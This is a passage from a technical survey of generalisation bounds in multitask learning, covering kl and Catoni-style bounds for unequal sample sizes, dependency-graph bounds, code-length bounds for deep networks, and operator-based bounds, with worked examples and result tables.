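Zakerinia and Lampert avoid the problem by giving each task its own divergence before combining them. Write R̂ₜ for the training error and Rₜ for the risk of Qₜ. Their Theorem 3.2 shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

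Σₜ nₜ kl(R̂ₜ|Rₜ) ≤ C + ln(1/δ) + Σₜ ln(2√nₜ).

The proof needs a bound on the mean of exp(nₜ kl(R̂ₜ|Rₜ)) for each task separately, and 2√nₜ is a valid one. Since the training sets are independent, these bounds multiply and their logarithms add. The disadvantage is that there is now one logarithm per task instead of one for the whole collection.

This inequality constrains all T risks jointly. The bound on the task-centric risk is the largest average of R₁, …, R_T that it allows, and finding this maximum generally requires numerical optimisation. When all training errors are zero, kl(0|R) = −ln(1 − R) and a short calculation is enough.

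In the ten-task example with C = 50, no training errors and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 50 + 3 + 39 = 92, where the 39 comes from the logarithms. The largest average risk that the constraint allows is 0.104, with a risk of 0.99 on the small task and 0.005 on each of the others. Theorem 2.1 gives 0.18 for the same C. A fast-rate bound based on n_min would give 0.41, even without its logarithmic terms.

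Almost all of the 0.104 comes from the small task, because its ten examples provide little information at this level of complexity. Unlike Hoeffding's inequality, the constraint uses the fact that this task's risk cannot exceed 1. The constraint also limits each task separately, because no term on the left is negative. In the example, the risk on any large task is at most 0.088. If one task's sample keeps growing and C stays fixed, the bound on that task's risk approaches its training error, however few examples the other tasks have.

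The theorem has a second version, named after Olivier Catoni, in which the training errors appear directly:

−Σₜ nₜ ln(1 − (1 − e^(−aₜ))Rₜ) ≤ Σₜ nₜaₜR̂ₜ + C + ln(1/δ).

The positive numbers aₜ must not depend on the data. The bound has no extra logarithms, but each training mistake on task t adds aₜ to the right-hand side. With no mistakes and very large aₜ, the bound in the example falls from 0.104 to about 0.100. One can try several sets of values and use a union bound to account for the choice.

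One can also impose both versions at once, again with a union bound. The set of risks with the highest average under one constraint may violate the other, so the combination can give a tighter bound than either alone. This cannot happen with a single task, where each constraint is an upper limit on one number.

For the sample-centric risk, the balanced proof still works because all examples have the same weight. Zakerinia and Lampert obtain

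kl(sample-centric training error|sample-centric risk) ≤ [C + ln(2√N/δ)] / N.

In the example this limits the sample-centric risk to 0.0064. The small task could still have a risk of 1, since that would add only 0.0011.

Both results extend to future tasks if the tasks and their sample sizes come from an environment. A second kl bound, with T in place of n, then accounts for having seen only T tasks. For instance, suppose the learning algorithm does not depend on the data, and the first bound limits the average risk on 100 training tasks to 0.01. With δ = 0.05, the expected risk on a future task is at most 0.096, compared with 0.193 from the square-root version.

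### Numerical comparisons

Zakerinia and Lampert first tested the bounds on MDPR, a collection of 953 product-review tasks with between 102 and 22,530 training examples each. They trained randomised linear classifiers with a shared, learned centre for the weights. To vary the difficulty, they multiplied the correct label by a factor between 0 and 0.1 and added the result to every input feature.

On the original data, the new task-centric bound was similar to the square-root bound, but it became clearly smaller as the tasks got easier and training errors fell. The bound based on n_min was always far worse than the square-root bound. For the sample-centric risk, the fast-rate bound was already better on the original data.

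The second test used a pretrained image network with about 5.5 million parameters, adapted through a compressed set of weights. The tasks came from two image collections, with three classes per task in CIFAR10 and ten in CIFAR100. The table gives the upper bounds on the error rate.

| Risk and bound | CIFAR10 tasks | CIFAR100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task-centric, square-root | 0.307 | 0.595 |
| Task-centric, fast rate with n_min | 0.347 | 0.616 |
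| Task-centric, Theorem 3.2, kl version | 0.272 | 0.591 |
| Task-centric, Theorem 3.2, Catoni version | 0.271 | 0.591 |
| Task-centric, both versions together | 0.270 | 0.591 |
| Sample-centric, square-root | 0.300 | 0.595 |
| Sample-centric, kl version | 0.265 | 0.593 |
| Sample-centric, Catoni version | 0.262 | 0.590 |

All of these bounds are below the error rates from random guessing, about 0.67 with three classes and 0.90 with ten. The fast-rate results lower the task-centric bound by about 12 per cent on CIFAR10 but by less than 1 per cent on CIFAR100, where training errors are too high for the faster rate to matter. Combining the two versions barely helps. These experiments compare guarantees for given models, so they do not show whether unequal sample sizes affect the accuracy of joint training.

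### One photograph with labels for many tasks

The bounds for independent tasks multiply n_h by T because each task adds new data. If 100 tasks all use the same 500 photographs, there are 50,000 labels but only 500 independent photographs.

In the earlier example with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ representations, the guarantee of 0.84 for each task's gap still holds, since a union bound does not require independence between tasks, but the proof of the 0.12 bound on the average gap fails. In the worst case, some loss of this kind is unavoidable. If all 100 tasks had the same labels, the data would be 100 copies of one training set, and the extra copies would provide no information for choosing a representation.

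Baxter considers a related case, in which all tasks share one distribution of inputs and every input is labelled for all tasks. The T training sets of n inputs then form one training set of nT inputs for an ordinary classification problem with many classes. For his neural networks, the required total nT is of order TK + W, ignoring the dependence on accuracy and confidence. This is proportional to the number of weights in the whole network, as expected from existing theory for such problems.

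With T = 100, K = 50 and W = 1,000,000, the bound is on the order of a million photographs, whether each one has a label for one task or for all 100. Baxter still prefers to treat face recognition as separate tasks, because the usual multiclass theory does not guarantee that the features will work for new faces.

### Dependency graphs

A dependency graph describes the cases between complete independence and complete overlap. It represents each example as a point and connects examples that depend on each other. *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (2022) explains that one can divide the examples into groups whose members are mutually independent, then apply the usual inequalities within each group.

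The bound loosens as more groups are needed. The fractional chromatic number χ is the smallest possible total weight of groups of independent examples, where groups may overlap as long as the weights of the groups containing any given example add up to 1. In Hoeffding's inequality, n examples then count as n/χ independent ones. If all the examples are independent, χ is 1. If a user's 1,000 photographs consist of bursts of five nearly identical shots, χ is 5 and the photographs count as 200 independent examples.

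The same calculation covers photographs that serve several tasks. If each photograph serves s tasks, the losses on it are all connected, so χ for the whole collection is s and the finite-class bound grows by a factor of √s. For 100 tasks with 500 examples each, the bound rises from 0.12 to 0.17 at s = 2. Beyond about s = 50, the pooled bound is worse than the separate guarantee of 0.84.

Wu, Li and Yin (2023), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Macro-AUC in Multi-label Learning*, prove a multitask bound in which each task has its own dependency graph with fractional chromatic number χₜ. They assume nothing about dependence between tasks. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all lists at once,

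task-centric risk ≤ training error + 2R\* + √( (ln(1/δ)/2) × mean of χₜ/nₜ ),

where R\* is a version of the Rademacher average adapted to the groups. If the examples within each task are independent, the mean of χₜ/nₜ is 1/n_h, and the harmonic mean appears once more. But the factor T is missing. In the ten-task example, the last term is 0.13, compared with 0.04 for independent tasks.

The proof loses this factor because it cannot multiply the contributions of different tasks. Instead it uses convexity, which ensures that the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, whether or not the tasks are independent.

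Sharing a representation does not reduce R\* either. The ordinary multitask average takes one maximum over all lists, so a single representation must fit the noise in every task. R\* takes a separate maximum for each task and each group, so the representation can differ each time. The theorem therefore allows shared inputs but gives only the guarantees of separate learning.

### Ranking with shared inputs

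Wu and colleagues apply the theorem to multi-label problems, where all T labels share the same n inputs. Their measure, macro-AUC, is the average over labels of the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Each training item for a label is a pair of one positive and one negative example, and two pairs are dependent if they share an example.

A label with 10 positive and 990 negative examples has 9,900 positive-negative pairs. These split into 990 groups of ten, with no example appearing twice in a group, so χ is 990 and the pairs count as only ten independent ones. In general, the effective sample size for a label is the number of examples in its rarer class.

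The effective number of examples per label can be very small. In Corel5k, which has 5,000 images and 374 labels, the harmonic mean is only about six, according to the imbalance figures that Wu and colleagues report. They acknowledge that their bounds can exceed 1 and mainly use them to compare training losses.

For the usual loss, which weights all examples equally, their bound contains an extra factor that is large when some label is very rare. This factor is 5,000 for Corel5k and 6.6 for Scene, a much more balanced image collection. Giving the positive and negative examples of each label equal total weight removes the factor. In experiments with linear models, this reweighting raised macro-AUC from 0.570 to 0.665 on Corel5k, but only from 0.927 to 0.929 on Scene. These improvements are consistent with the comparison of the bounds, although the bounds are too loose to predict either score.

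Shao and Wu (2025), in *Sharper Concentration Inequalities for Multi-Graph Dependent Variables*, obtain faster rates for dependent data by using the variance of the losses as well as their range. They prove versions of Bennett's and Talagrand's inequalities for tasks with separate dependency graphs, and combine them with a local Rademacher average. For the ranking problem with kernel predictors, the excess risk falls as 1/n if the kernel has finite rank, and as ln(n)/n if its eigenvalues decay exponentially. Without such decay, the rate is still 1/√n, as in the earlier result.

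These are rates in the number of examples, and adding tasks does not lower the bound. The constants are also large. With the most favourable variance constant, B = 1, and δ = 0.05, the confidence term alone is about 225 times the mean of χₜ/nₜ. In the ten-task example, this term is 2.4 even when the examples within each task are independent, so the bound is vacuous. Shao and Wu attribute part of the looseness to repeated use of the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality and leave the extension to neural networks for future work.

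## Getting a numerical guarantee for a trained network

A useful numerical guarantee for a deep network trained on several tasks is an upper limit on its error rate that can be calculated from the training data and is clearly below 1. Few of the bounds discussed so far can provide this, because the others either contain unknown constants or exceed 1 at realistic sample sizes. Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert (2025) obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for deep multitask networks in *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning*. Their method measures how briefly one can describe the trained networks.

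### Why the usual bounds are vacuous for deep networks

VC bounds depend on the VC dimension v, which for networks of piecewise-linear units is at least of the order of the number of weights. Deep networks often have more weights than training examples. One network in the experiments below has about 5.5 million weights, and its 30 tasks have 37,440 examples in total. For large v, the VC bound with the factor of 32 needs about 228 examples per unit of v to fall below 1. If v is 5.5 million, that is about 1.3 billion examples, even though sharing the weights across tasks means counting them once instead of 30 times.

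Norm-based bounds use the size of the weight matrices instead of the number of weights. A matrix of norm 2 can double the distance between two inputs, so ten such layers can multiply it by 1,024, and the bound contains this product. A bound of 1,024/√(nT) falls below 1 only with more than a million examples across all tasks. The trained network may stretch distances much less, because the direction one layer stretches most is usually not the one the next layer stretches most. Nicosia and Pardalos (2025), in *On the Koopman-Based Generalization Bounds for Multi-Task Deep Learning*, say that this dependence on depth limits the practical relevance of norm-based results. Factors for rank and dimension typically multiply across layers too, though *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers* (2025) uses Maurer's chain rule to show that low-rank layers can prevent this.

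Both kinds of bound hold for every network in the class, including networks that training never finds. If the class can fit every labelling of the training inputs, the Rademacher average of its zero-one losses is exactly 1/2, so the term 2R in the Rademacher bound is 1, and a sharper estimate of the average would not reduce it. A single gap that is valid for every network in the class must also be valid for those that fit pure noise. A useful bound must therefore give different networks in the same class different gaps.

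### From counting predictors to measuring code length

The finite-class bound divides the acceptable failure probability δ equally among all candidates. It can also be divided unequally. Give every predictor a binary code, chosen so that no code is the beginning of another. By the Kraft-McMillan inequality, the values of 2^(−length) then add up to at most 1, so a predictor with a code of b bits can receive the share δ × 2^(−b). Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all predictors at once,

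gap ≤ √( [b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / (2n) ).

Zakerinia and colleagues take this result from a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David. If all N candidates have codes of log₂ N bits, the result reduces to the finite-class bound. If the code lengths differ, a network that memorises random labels may need a very long code and so get a useless bound, but this no longer affects the bound for a network with a short code.

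Apart from the confidence term, the bound on the gap is 0.59 times the square root of the number of code bits per training example. With 2,000 examples, a gap of 0.1 allows a code of only 58 bits, less than two ordinary 32-bit weights take up. The code therefore cannot store all the weights of even a small network.

### Training all tasks in a learned subspace

Li and colleagues showed in 2018 that networks can often learn well when training is confined to a random subspace of the possible weights. Training then adjusts a few hundred coordinates, and a fixed random matrix expands them into a full set of weights. Zakerinia and colleagues extend this to several tasks by learning the subspace itself:

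1. Before training, they fix the starting weights θ₀ and draw K random matrices P₁, …, P_K. Each matrix turns a vector of q numbers into a full set of network weights.
2. All tasks share K learnable vectors v₁, …, v_K of q numbers each. The products P₁v₁, …, P_Kv_K are K directions in the space of weights.
3. Each task has K learnable coordinates, and the weights of its network are θ₀ plus the corresponding combination of the K directions.

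Training adjusts the shared vectors and the coordinates at the same time. The tasks share a subspace of weights rather than a feature extractor, so any layer can differ between tasks.

The shared part has W = qK adjustable numbers and each of the T tasks has K coordinates, which makes W/T + K numbers per task. The same expression appears in Baxter's requirement on the number of examples per task for neural network features.

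The intrinsic dimension of a set of tasks is the smallest number of coordinates per task with which networks trained separately in random subspaces reach 90 per cent of the average accuracy of ordinary, separately trained networks. The amortised intrinsic dimension is the smallest value of W/T + K with which joint training reaches the same accuracy. For example, if the intrinsic dimension is 400 and all tasks are identical, one direction is enough and the amortised dimension is 400/T + 1. If the tasks have nothing in common, each probably needs its own direction, which would make the amortised dimension 400 + T, slightly worse than for separate training.

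Zakerinia and colleagues measured both dimensions on six collections of tasks. Two use the MNIST digits. In one, 200 pixels are shuffled differently for each task, and in the other, the ten labels are permuted differently for each task. The Folktables tasks are to predict from census data whether a person's income is above a threshold, with one task per region. The product tasks are to classify reviews as positive or negative, with one task per product. The CIFAR tasks are of the same kind as those in the section on unequal sample sizes.

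| Tasks and network | T | n | Weights in the network | Target accuracy | Separate dimension | Joint dimension per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, shuffled pixels | 30 | 2,000 | 21,840 | 85% | 400 | 31.6 |
| MNIST, permuted labels | 30 | 2,000 | 21,840 | 87% | 300 | 166.6 |
| Folktables | 60 | 900 | 11,810 | 65% | 50 | 10 |
| Product reviews | 60 | 2,000 | 13,730 | 75% | 50 | 10 |
| CIFAR10, convolutional | 100 | 453 | 121,182 | 63% | 200 | 12 |
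| CIFAR10, transformer | 30 | 1,248 | 5,526,346 | 80% | 200 | 26.7 |
| CIFAR100, convolutional | 100 | 450 | 128,832 | 40% | 1,500 | 36 |
| CIFAR100, transformer | 30 | 1,250 | 5,543,716 | 65% | 550 | 100 |

Joint training needed fewer numbers per task in every case. The reduction was smallest for permuted labels, where the model used 50 directions for 30 tasks. In further MNIST experiments with 600 examples per task, the amortised dimension fell as the number of tasks rose from 10 to 100. The values for joint training are upper limits on what is necessary, because a design that used prior knowledge about the tasks might need fewer numbers.

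### Bounding the risk by the total code length

To turn these numbers into a bound, one has to write them down in bits. Let b₀ be the length of the code for the shared part and b₁ the length of a single code for all the task-specific parts, which may depend on the shared part. Theorem 2 of Zakerinia and colleagues gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all encodable networks at once,

average gap ≤ √( [(b₀ + b₁) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / (2nT) ).

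The proof is the same as for one task. Each combination of a shared part and a list of networks gets a failure probability of δ × 2^(−b₀−b₁), and Hoeffding's inequality applies to all nT losses. The shared part counts only once, as ln|H| does in the finite-class bound.

Theorem 3 is the corresponding fast-rate version, which uses the divergence kl between two coin tosses from the section on unequal sample sizes:

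kl(training error|risk) ≤ [(b₀ + b₁) ln 2 + ln(2√(nT)/δ)] / (nT).

Neither theorem specifies what the tasks share. *Generalization Guarantees for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning* (Lampert, 2025) lists several options besides a subspace, including a feature extractor, a prototype network from which each task deviates slightly, and a small set of base networks from which each task picks one. If the shared part is empty and each task has its own code, the theorems describe independent learning.

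In the experiments, the code uses two codebooks, one for the shared vectors and one for the coordinates, each with 3 to 30 values. After ordinary training, Zakerinia and colleagues cluster the learned numbers, replace each one with the nearest cluster centre, and train the rounded network a little further. The code consists of the codebook values at 16 bits each, the frequency of each value, and the sequence of values. Arithmetic coding compresses this sequence by using fewer bits for frequent values.

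Encoding all tasks together saves space because the tasks share one codebook and one table of frequencies. In an example with the 60 Folktables tasks, the 300 coordinates took 1,124 bits in total, or about 19 per task. Separate codes would have taken 43 bits per task.

### The shuffled-pixel tasks as an illustration

For the shuffled pixels, joint training uses 10 directions with 65 numbers each and 10 coordinates for each of 30 tasks, for a total of 650 + 300 = 950 numbers. Separate training uses 400 numbers per task. If, for illustration, each number takes 8 bits, the joint code has 7,600 bits for 60,000 examples, and each separate code has 3,200 bits for 2,000 examples. The table compares the resulting code-length terms, without the small confidence term, with those from the paper's code lengths.

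| Design | Bits per task | Code-length term |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration: all 21,840 weights at 32 bits, separately | 698,880 | 11.0 |
| Illustration: 400 numbers per task at 8 bits, separately | 3,200 | 0.74 |
| Illustration: 950 numbers in all at 8 bits, jointly | 253 | 0.21 |
| Paper's code, separately | 855 | 0.39 |
| Paper's code, jointly | 94 | 0.13 |

The paper's codes use fewer than 8 bits per number. If the networks in the final bounds have the same dimensions as those in the illustration, the joint code uses about 3 bits per number.

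The bound on the error rate also includes the training error, which was 0.101 for the joint networks and 0.234 for the separate ones. Theorem 2 therefore bounds the average error of the joint networks by 0.230, and Theorem 3 by 0.196. The bound for separate training is 0.612.

### How the bounds compare with actual errors

Zakerinia and colleagues don't report test errors for the rounded networks to which the bounds apply. The table instead gives the error rate implied by the target accuracy, such as 0.15 for an accuracy of 85 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because it describes the networks before rounding, which may have different dimensions. The table also shows the training error of the rounded joint networks and the error rate of random guessing. The bounds for transformers come from Lampert's slides.

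| Tasks and network | Separate, bound | Joint, Theorem 2 | Joint, Theorem 3 | Joint training error | Error at target accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, shuffled pixels | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| MNIST, permuted labels | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Folktables | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Product reviews | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
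| CIFAR10, convolutional | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR10, transformer | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR100, convolutional | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR100, transformer | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

All the bounds are below 1 and therefore non-vacuous, but four of the eight for separate training are still higher than the error rate of guessing. All the bounds for joint training are below that rate, some by a wide margin, though the one for CIFAR100 with convolutional networks is only slightly below it.

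The bounds for separate training appear to come from the fast-rate version, because the square-root version would give about 1.29 for the convolutional networks on CIFAR100 with the reported code lengths. The fair comparison is therefore with Theorem 3.

These are again comparisons between upper bounds. For the convolutional networks on CIFAR10, the training errors of joint and separate learning are practically equal, at 0.305 and 0.304. The bound improves from 0.87 to 0.53 entirely because the code is shorter, at 65 bits per task instead of 543.

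If the only goal is a numerical guarantee, a held-out sample does better than a code-length bound. If 200 examples of each shuffled-pixel task are held out of training, Hoeffding's inequality limits the average gap on these 6,000 examples to 0.016, for any network and without compression. A code-length bound lets the learner train on all the data. It also offers a reason why the networks generalise, which is that a short description is enough to specify them.

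The learned subspace can also be reused for a new task. Zakerinia and colleagues add random directions, in case the learned ones are not sufficient, and train only the coordinates. The subspace does not depend on the new task's data, so its description adds nothing to the code length. Transfer lowered the bound from 0.60 to 0.15 for a new shuffled-pixel task and from 0.58 to 0.50 for a new permuted-label task. These guarantees use the new task's own training examples, so they don't require the task to come from the same environment as the others.

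### Bounds based on operators

Other recent work keeps Rademacher averages but describes each layer by its effect on functions. The Koopman operator of a layer turns a function g into the function g(layer(x)). It is linear in g even if the layer is nonlinear, so a deep network becomes a product of linear operators applied to the network's final map. The Rademacher average is then at most the product of the norm of the final map, the norms of all the operators and a term of order 1/√n. Hashimoto and colleagues developed this approach for networks with one output. Nicosia and Pardalos extended it to several tasks in December 2025, in a paper whose published version also lists Mohammadigohari and Di Fatta as authors. *Operator-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Multitask Deep Learning* (Mohammadigohari, Borsani and Di Fatta, August 2026) revised and extended the results.

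For an invertible p × p weight matrix A, the corresponding factor in the August paper is

max(1, ‖A‖^s) / √|det A|,

where ‖A‖ is the largest singular value and s, which must exceed p/2, is the smoothness of the functions in the space. If A is orthogonal, the factor is 1 at any width. This is the main advantage over bounds that increase with the width.

The advantage disappears quickly as A moves away from orthogonality. Suppose half the singular values of a layer of width 100 are 1.01 and the other half are 1/1.01. The determinant is 1, but s is above 50, so the factor is at least 1.64. Ten such layers multiply the bound by more than 140. If the singular values are 2 and 1/2 instead, a single layer contributes a factor of about 10¹⁵.

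Activation functions also contribute factors to the bound. A smooth version of the leaky ReLU with slope 0.1 for negative inputs shrinks volumes by a factor of 10 per coordinate, so at width 100 the norm of its Koopman operator is at least about 10⁵⁰. The bound is therefore independent of width only if one ignores the activation factors.

The assumptions exclude most standard networks. No layer may be narrower than the one before it. Activations must be smooth and have a well-behaved inverse, which rules out the ordinary ReLU. The final map must approach zero as inputs grow large, and its norm must have a known upper bound.

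The bounds also don't show that additional tasks help. The December theorem multiplies the complexity by T√U, where U is the sum of one positive number per task. If these numbers are all 1, the factor is T^1.5, although the last line of the proof has T². Averaging over tasks divides this by T, which leaves at least √T. The August version replaces the factor with the square root of the trace of a matrix M that describes how the outputs are related. With T unrelated outputs, the bound on the average loss is still √T times the bound for one task. If the outputs are nearly identical and M reflects this, the factor √T disappears, but the bound doesn't fall below that for one task, as expected, since all the outputs share the same n inputs.

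Nicosia and Pardalos also state that a different function space gives a tighter bound than that of Hashimoto and colleagues. The new bound has a factor of ‖A‖ per layer, but for a layer with a single weight of 4, this factor is 4, compared with 2 in the older bound. Mohammadigohari and colleagues no longer describe the new function space as a general improvement. Their version covers networks with one-dimensional layers, no biases and weights of absolute value at most 1, and they note that the two bounds apply to different classes of functions.

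*Operator-Based Generalization Bound for Deep Learning* (Nicosia and Pardalos, 2025), the other December paper, combines an operator bound for the lower layers with any other bound for the upper ones. This would suit networks that widen near the input and narrow near the output. The paper also bounds the complexity of deep kernel methods. One formula there appears to fall as 1/n, but the proposition it follows from gives only 1/√n. With n = 2,000 examples, the two rates differ by a factor of about 45.

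Neither December paper evaluates its bounds numerically. The August paper reports experiments on synthetic data and MNIST, but uses substitute quantities because the networks violate the theorem's assumptions. The substitutes add the identity matrix inside the determinant to prevent division by zero. Mohammadigohari and colleagues state that the results do not evaluate the proved bounds.

The MNIST experiment used the substitutes as penalties during training, and average test accuracy was higher with one of the two. But the printed formula makes that penalty only about 10⁻⁵⁹ for the first layer at the orthogonal starting weights, and even smaller for the second. This is far too small to influence training, so unless the code differs from the formula, the higher accuracy probably has another cause.

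### A checklist for reported values

These questions help in judging a reported bound, here the value of 0.196 for the shuffled-pixel tasks.

- What was fixed before anyone saw the data? The random matrices, the starting weights and the coding scheme must not depend on the training sample. Anything chosen with the help of the data has to be part of the code. Zakerinia and colleagues include their tuned settings, which have about 28,500 possible combinations and so need only 15 bits. For the transformers, the starting weights come from training on ImageNet, another image collection. They cost no bits as long as the training images of the new tasks were not used to produce them.
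- Are all the constants known? Theorems 2 and 3 contain only the code length, the sample sizes, the training error and δ. The operator bounds also require the norms of the final map and the activation operators.
- Is the certified model the one in use? The value of 0.196 applies to the rounded networks in the learned subspace. It says nothing about an ordinary network trained on the same data, which may well be more accurate. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, criticise earlier non-vacuous bounds for often requiring such extensive changes to the model, and look for bounds that need none.
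- Which error does the value limit? Here it is the average over 30 tasks, so up to 11 of them could still have an error rate of 0.5 or more. The theorems also assume equal sample sizes. For unequal ones, the later bounds of Zakerinia and Lampert apply.
- What would a trivial method achieve? Guessing has an error rate of 0.90 on these tasks, so 0.196 is informative.
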